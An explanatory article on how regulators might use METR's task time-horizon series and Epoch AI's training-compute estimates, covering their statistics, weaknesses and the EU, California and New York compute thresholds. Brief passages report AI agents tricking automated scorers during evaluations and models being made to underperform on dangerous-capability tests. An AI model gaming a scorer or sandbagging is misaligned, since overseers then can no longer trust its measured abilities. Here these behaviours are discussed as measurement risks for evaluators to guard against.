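# Long-running measurements of AI capability and risk for use by regulators

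## What a measurement series is and what regulators need from one

A measurement series is a sequence of values produced by measuring the same quantity repeatedly, using a stated method, so that readers can compare one year's value with the next. Governments already act on such series, including unemployment rates and air-pollution readings. Several organisations now keep them for artificial intelligence. Some record how much computing is used to train each model, and others set every new model the same tasks. These series appeal to regulators because they give advance warning. AI models change within months and rules take longer to write, so an official who can see where a quantity is heading can prepare for it.

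The best-known of these charts comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) plots the length of the tasks each AI model can complete against the model's release date. Length is measured in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. A model's time horizon is the human time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times professionals on software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The values in the first three columns below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last column is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon in minutes.

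| Model | Released | Time horizon | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 9.5 |

METR issued a new round of results in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks continues to grow, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

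These numbers are easy to misread, and much of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, is meant to prevent mistakes. A three-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not cover everything a person can do in three hours. The times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and a colleague who knew the code would need less time. The 50% success rate also averages over tasks with very different results. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

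### How a point gets onto the chart

METR's collection of tasks is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed a version with 228 tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so to attempt a job of several hours it has to run as an agent, using tools over many steps to reach a goal. The scaffold is the software that runs the model and gives it those tools.

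For each new model, METR first tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures caused by the set-up. This is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. It matters especially to regulators because a badly elicited model looks weaker, and so safer, than it is. METR then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, and people review the runs in which the model may have tricked the scorer instead of doing the work.

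The trend most readers care about includes only frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability available when they were released. A small, cheap model released last week would add a low point to the chart but no information about the limit of the technology.

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. On an ordinary axis tall enough to show Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours, GPT-4's four minutes and o1's forty are both barely above zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 4 to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 4 to 8 hours, and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

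The slope of that line gives the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. Write H for the time horizon and t for the date in years, and let the line be

log₂ H = a + b·t

H doubles whenever its base-2 logarithm rises by 1. If the logarithm rises by b per year, that takes 1/b years, or 12/b months. Over a full year H multiplies by 2 to the power b. The first and last rows of the table will do as an example: the logarithm rises by 7.5 in 35 months, so b is about 2.6 and the doubling time about 4.7 months. (A proper estimate fits the line to all the models and not just to two.)

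Kwa, West and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. With a seven-month doubling time, b is 12/7, or 1.71 doublings per year, which multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 each year (2 to the power 1.71). With the 3.6 months that Faisal reports, b is 3.33 and the yearly factor is about 10. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives similar factors, about 3 before 2024 and about 10 after. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a difference of a few months in doubling time greatly changes yearly growth.

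### What an official could do with it

The simplest use of a measurement series is forecasting. Suppose an agency wants rules in force before AI agents can complete tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. That is 3.7 doublings from the February 2026 figure of twelve hours. If task length doubles every seven months, the agency has until the spring of 2028; if it doubles every 3.6 months, the agency has until the spring of 2027. A rule that takes eighteen months to write would be ready in time only if the slower trend holds.

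Even expert forecasts of this kind can go wrong quickly. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within six weeks, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate was itself very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

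Besides using the series for forecasting, an official can use it as an indicator or a trigger. An indicator is a measured value that officials weigh with other evidence. A trigger is part of a rule under which a defined duty or review follows when the value crosses a stated threshold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, want governments to fix in advance the observable events that would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on their own. They include time horizons among the indicators worth tracking, but they trust several imperfect signals together more than any single metric. Their advice is about indicators, and a trigger needs a more defensible number because a company on the wrong side of the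 threshold has good reason to challenge how the number was produced.

### Six tests for a usable series

The first requirement is a constant method. If the method changes between two points, the difference between them combines the change in the models with the change in the method. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". Some parts of the method have to change, however. A scaffold built for a 2023 model might hold back a 2026 model, so the series needs a fixed rule for choosing the scaffold.

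A series also needs tasks that are too hard for the best current model, since regulators ask about the newest models. A benchmark becomes saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks and it no longer distinguishes between them. Lee's example is MMLU, a quiz across many academic subjects, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so little is left to measure. In the version of METR's chart that ran until May 2026, the hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and METR marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

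The unit should also have a meaning outside the test. A legislator can make sense of twelve hours of a programmer's work, but not of a score of 90 per cent on MMLU. Nguyen and Fithian call this use of an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do, so claims about big leaps and small increments have no firm basis. This is a good objection to reading the chart as a gauge of intelligence, but it has less force against a rule that refers to the unit itself, such as one about software tasks of a given length.

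Publishing data and code lets outsiders find mistakes before a court does. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in the pseudonymous LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

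Timely release matters more when the measured quantity grows faster. At the recent pace, the frontier doubles in 3.6 months, so a value published that late is half the current one. METR needs one to two weeks or more to evaluate a model and does not promise to cover every model. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

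Finally, a series used in regulation has to resist gaming that pushes scores up or down. Scores rise when test questions leak into training data, which is known as contamination, and when developers tune their models to the benchmarks buyers use to compare them. A legal duty that began at a high score would also tempt developers to make their models do badly on purpose.

### Where the tests conflict

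No series can do well on all six. The sharpest conflict is between openness and resistance to gaming, because publishing a task lets anyone check it for errors but also lets anyone train a model on it. METR compromises by publishing its results and code but keeping some tasks private, which it runs only through providers that retain no data. Outsiders can then redo the statistics, but they can't answer every question. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which might change the doubling time, and had to ask METR for the data. Sarma and colleagues favour test sets held back under strict access controls and kept outside the AI companies. This protects the tasks, but the public has to trust whoever keeps them instead of checking the tasks itself.

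Adding harder tasks to measure more capable models causes two problems. First, it changes the test, which makes new results harder to compare with old ones. After the January revision, METR could not directly compare growth rates over the whole period because it had not remeasured the models from before 2023. Second, the unit of measurement is the time a human takes to complete a task, which is expensive to measure for long tasks, so the series relies more on expert estimates as tasks get longer. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming anyone with a job would take it on. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the times in the November suite are also estimates.

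Speed also conflicts with care. METR's one to two weeks include time to restart broken runs and have people review suspected cheating. An agency that demanded a figure on release day would get one produced without those steps.

### The comparison with the Keeling Curve

Steinhardt (2026), in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, presents the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as a model for measuring AI. Steinhardt describes several ways measurement helped climate policy. Records of carbon dioxide and temperature guided strategy by showing that warming was happening and how fast. Satellite images of methane changed incentives by tying each leak to an operator. Other instruments made rules enforceable. For example, the chassis dynamometer, which simulates road resistance, made fuel-efficiency standards for cars possible by giving regulators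 repeatable measurements.

Steinhardt groups METR's time horizons with the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, as a way to track capability growth and "calibrate policy thresholds". Steinhardt lists the AI counterparts of the dynamometer, which would be accounting for computing power and agreed evaluation standards, as things still to build. The analogy therefore supports using the time-horizon chart as an indicator but not as grounds for penalties, since regulators don't fine power stations based on the Keeling Curve. Steinhardt also grants that carbon dioxide was the easier case, because scientists had already traced the path from emissions to warming, whereas it is less obvious what to measure in AI.

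Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among others. But they think the comparison with the Keeling Curve needs qualifying. A time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct reading of a physical quantity, so better statistics can move old points, as theirs do. METR's usual method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. When Nguyen and Fithian drop that assumption, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is then much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on the chart. On the Keeling Curve, by contrast, a part per million of carbon dioxide is the same amount everywhere. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes,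 the new estimates fall outside METR's published 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and ErnestScribbler likewise found the rate more robust than the levels. This is awkward for a regulator because, although a forecast depends mostly on the rate, applying a legal threshold of, say, 40 hours depends on the level for one particular model.

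## Training compute as a series and as a legal threshold

Legislators have already attached duties to one AI measurement, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In the European Union, providers have extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's threshold is 10^26. Training compute is a count, so it doesn't depend on statistical choices as a time horizon does. Developers can estimate it for their own models before training starts, but everyone else has to infer it from what the developers publish.

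### How to estimate training compute

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. That makes six:

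training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 63% of the EU line. The developer would cross the line by training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3-70B is roughly this size, and Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, lists it at 7.9 × 10^24, a quarter more than the rule gives.

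The rule needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database's methods, counts only the active part. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them per token, so its estimated training compute is just 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other main method starts from the hardware:

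training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, which OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

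Whether a model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP can depend on the utilisation assumed. If an outsider knows only that a company ran 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, for 24 days, the estimated total is 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.04 × 10^25 at 50%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, makes the total harder to estimate because it uses chips less efficiently. In its work on company spending, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for the earlier stages.

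When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to infer a new model's compute from its score. In checks on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They are also circular for a regulator, who cares about compute because it should predict capability, since they are themselves derived from measured capability.

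### Epoch AI's series

The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. The long-run trend uses only "notable" models. A model counts as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, a high training cost, a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or historical importance, and staff can add others at their discretion.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4 to 6 times per year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. For 428 notable models of all kinds since 2010, the estimate is 4.7 times per year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2 (the headline above that analysis gives 4.4).

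These intervals are narrow because the series is long. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an earlier edition, found growth of 4.1 times per year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval from 3.7 to 4.6. For the period after February 2022, which covered only about two years of data, the estimate was 4.4 and the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, wide enough to include both modest and very rapid growth.

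Compute estimates for individual models are much less reliable than the trend. The best breakdown of their sources is Epoch AI's list of 33 models that it estimated, in mid-2025, to be above the EU threshold. Epoch graded nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The list bases only one estimate, for Inflection-2, on a compute figure reported directly by the developer. The other high-precision estimates mostly rest on published parameter counts and dataset sizes. Many of the low-precision and speculative ones, including those for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, rest on benchmark scores. Epoch believed another 22 models were below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they were above it.

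Epoch AI's database gives its "confident" estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, its "likely" ones a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones a factor of 31. A confident estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 therefore has a 90% interval of 2.1 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25.

A revised compute figure can move a model across a legal threshold even though the model itself hasn't changed. The mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, but Epoch AI's trend data, which run to September 2025, put it at 2.1 × 10^26, about twice the threshold. The figure for Inflection-2.5 fell from 1.0 × 10^25 to 8.0 × 10^24, which took it below the EU threshold.

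Epoch AI has also changed its definitions. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the database's main page, still gives the citation bar for notability as 1,000, not 5,000. In April 2025, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* defined frontier models as the top five by training compute at release. The definition now covers the top ten, but the dashboard's growth rate still refers to the top five. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry on the citation bar, and its last entry dates from July 2025. Anyone can download the data and test whether these changes affect the trend, but a regulator shouldn't have to compare web pages to find them.

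The trend also depends on the estimates being unbiased, an assumption that is getting harder to defend. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5 times per year would have taken the frontier to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or there may have been larger runs whose compute outsiders could not estimate. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at roughly 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but that is a commentator's guess.

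### The lines in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the Act's definition of these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...", so the standard moves as the technology advances. Article 51(2) adds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, above which models "are presumed to be general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", according to guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued that July. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models using criteria such as parameter count and dataset size.

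The legal definition therefore moves with the frontier, but the compute threshold is fixed. At 5 times per year, frontier training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, and Grok 4 already used 50 times the threshold.

Article 51(3) of the Act allows the Commission to change the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

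The guidelines set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, ten times the figure in the draft (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The provider of a distilled or compressed model must include the larger original model's compute in its total (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute (Slaughter and May, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

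California's SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to change the Act's definitions, but the Legislature decides whether to change them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) therefore overstates the requirement when it describes the definitions as "to be updated annually".

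New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments adopted California's categories of developer. The threshold is written into the statute, and legislators had to amend the definitions around it within a year of passing them. Both state laws also face a political risk, because President Trump's National Policy Framework for AI calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

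The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Those thresholds were provisional, as the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

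| Law | Compute line | Status in December 2026 | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect since January 2026 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Number written into the statute |
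| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 | Commerce Secretary, by regular updates |

### Why a fixed line changes meaning

Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the eight-month rate has held since, a developer could match a 10^25-FLOP model from 2023 with about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026, a twenty-third as much. Across the 95% interval, the fraction ranges from about a sixth to a 150th. Epoch AI's benchmark checks include a small example of this efficiency gain. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to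 train, but its scores suggested 4.6 × 10^24.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, lets a model below the compute threshold gain capability from a model above it. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter base model. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while distillation from R1 brought it to 72.6%. The EU guidelines account for distillation by adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total. In January 2026, National Law Review described the RAISE Act as also covering distilled models, but that description predates the final amendments.

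Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of capability with relatively little compute. DeepSeek made R1 by further training its V3 model. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 took 4.0 × 10^24, an increase of about 18%, while the AIME score in DeepSeek's paper rose from 39.2% to 79.8%. An outside company that did the same to someone else's model would stay well below the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines. A shift towards this kind of training also broke the pattern of each flagship model using more compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training. It adds that the count covers only the final run, and that OpenAI's total development compute for GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

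A model can also improve after training if its operator lets it compute for longer on each question. When ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much compute per task. Both runs had the same training compute, so a threshold on training compute can't distinguish them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how much developers disclose, gave an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. A law based on training compute can still work, since developers know how much they used, but this opacity makes it harder for anyone else to notice when a developer should have reported and didn't.

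Growth in spending pushes many ordinary models over a fixed compute threshold, even though some capable ones stay below it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. A regulator that planned to examine each model closely would need either a much larger staff or a higher threshold.

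### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it before a model can do any harm, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, so they propose using it as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold would lead to notification and testing, and the test results would help decide which precautions the developer must take.

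Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, was far more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overrate their ability to predict which abilities appear at a given scale. One example is Llama 3-8B, which outperforms the older Falcon-180B. Training the smaller model took less than a fifth as much compute, by Epoch AI's figures. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change with the distribution of current models, combined with other measures of risk.

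The benchmark method described earlier offers some evidence on this dispute. Compute and benchmark scores track each other closely enough for Epoch AI to estimate one from the other to within a factor of about two, but only among models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. So compute sorts models fairly well within a generation but not across generations. A filter only has to sort the models of its own time, which favours Heim and Koessler as long as someone keeps updating the threshold. Hooker's objection is strongest against a threshold that stays unchanged in a statute for years, and Heim and Koessler also say that regulators should update theirs.

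Events since 2024 have given both sides something. R1 was among the strongest reasoning models available when it came out, at less than half of the EU line and a twenty-fifth of California's. That is the kind of miss Hooker warned about. Legislators have kept compute as the entry test but stopped relying on it alone. New York's amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue has an obvious gap of its own, and California's lawmakers admitted as much. The findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. (Thresholds based on measured capability are another possible replacement.)

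Another option is to measure a company's total compute instead of the compute used to train one model. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). This measure would include the compute used for experiments and for generating long answers, which a count of one training run leaves out, but it wouldn't identify which model deserved attention.

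### Compute on the six tests

Unlike a benchmark score, training compute has no maximum, so it cannot saturate. It is also available early. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Outside estimates come later, though Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release.

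The compute series has a more mixed record on keeping its method constant. An operation is nearly the same thing in 2026 as in 2012, but Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, and chips can perform low-precision operations faster. Deciding which computation to count is a larger problem. Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column, while California's SB 53 counts it towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. An official who used Epoch's public series to predict how many models the law will cover would be comparing two slightly different quantities.

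A safety regulator can readily convert a count of 10^26 operations into chips, electricity and money, but not into what a model can do, which is what the regulator most wants to know. The relationship between operations and capability also changes every year. The series is only partly open, because Epoch AI publishes its methods and data but the developers keep most of the inputs private.

Making a model perform badly can lower its score on a test of dangerous capabilities but not its training compute. A developer can still stay under a compute threshold by stopping a training run just short of it, or by putting its effort into distillation and longer answers instead. Counting compute cumulatively prevents some of this avoidance, but it depends on companies keeping honest records of every stage of training, and no outside database has the access needed to check those records.

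## Task time horizons and how they are estimated

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure what a finished model can do in one broad kind of work, whereas training compute measures what goes into the model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started the series in March with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which tested models released since 2019 on 170 tasks and produced the seven-month doubling time mentioned earlier. They later added "Software" to the title, making it a better description of the evidence.

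### Tasks, people and runs

The 170 tasks come from three collections. HCAST supplies 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven open-ended research problems in machine learning, and METR counts each as eight hours. The remaining 66 are single steps of a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these because GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so the series could not have reached back to 2019 without them.

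| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

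A program scores every attempt. Some tasks have a right answer, while others have a graded score, such as how fast the finished code runs. For graded tasks, METR sets a pass mark at the level people reached, and any score below it counts as a failure. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run thousands of attempts and hold them all to the same standard, but it excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

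METR measures a task's human time by paying professionals to do it and timing them. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which for n attempts is the nth root of the product of their times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic chart because someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long cancel out. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

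METR excludes failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. Excluding the rest makes tasks look shorter than they are, since a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable attempt, so its researchers estimated the time. In the later set of 228 tasks, experts supplied the time for 29%, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

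The agents then attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. METR made about eight runs per task in the original study and now makes about six. It uses language models and keyword searches to select runs for people to review for cheating. The result is a list of passes and failures, each with a human time for the task.

### The curve behind each point

METR assumes that a model's odds of success fall by the same factor every time the task doubles in length. In symbols,

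logit p = α − β log₂ t

where t is the human time in minutes, p is the probability of success, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling. For each model, METR's software finds the α and β under which the recorded passes and failures are most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that a set of near-identical crossword puzzles can't dominate the result.

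The horizons follow from the formula. At a 50% chance of success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.386, and

80% horizon = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

A model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 2^6 = 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 2^4.614, or about 24.5 minutes. Its chance of success is 73% on a 32-minute task and 27% on a 128-minute task.

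The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 2^(ln 4/β), so it depends only on the slope, β, and is 2.6 when β is 1. The average slope in METR's original study was about 0.6, which gives a ratio of about 5, and Kwa and colleagues did find that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

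Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. Better performance on very long tasks can flatten a model's curve and so lower its 80% horizon, as METR acknowledges. Similarly, better performance on very short tasks can lower the 50% horizon. In a March note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's data to show it passing every task under 15 minutes. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by sloping gently, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

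If a legal duty began at a 50% time horizon of ten hours, a developer could escape it by fixing its model's mistakes on easy tasks, an absurd result that is possible because those fixes can lower the estimated horizon. A regulator could avoid this by specifying success rates on tasks of a stated length, or a curve that is less sensitive to stray failures.

Toby Ord proposes another curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which success may decline exponentially as tasks get longer. If an agent runs the same risk of making a mistake that makes it fail the task in every minute the task would take a human, its 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon. The model with a 64-minute 50% horizon would then have an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes instead of 24.5. Barry tried a range of reasonable curves on Claude Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor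 of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Of these curves, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it is simpler than the one METR publishes.

### The first results

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates, which gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. The revised edition, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and reports a doubling time of 207 days. The 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate as the 50% horizons.

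The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's estimated horizon because the estimates share errors. If METR picked unusually easy two-hour tasks, it would overestimate the horizon of every model near that level, and the trend line would move up without its slope changing much.

The researchers also read failed runs to see how the failures had changed. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were also harder. Extrapolating the trend, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. At the 2026 rate of growth, it would reach that length well before late 2028.

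### How much of a job a horizon covers

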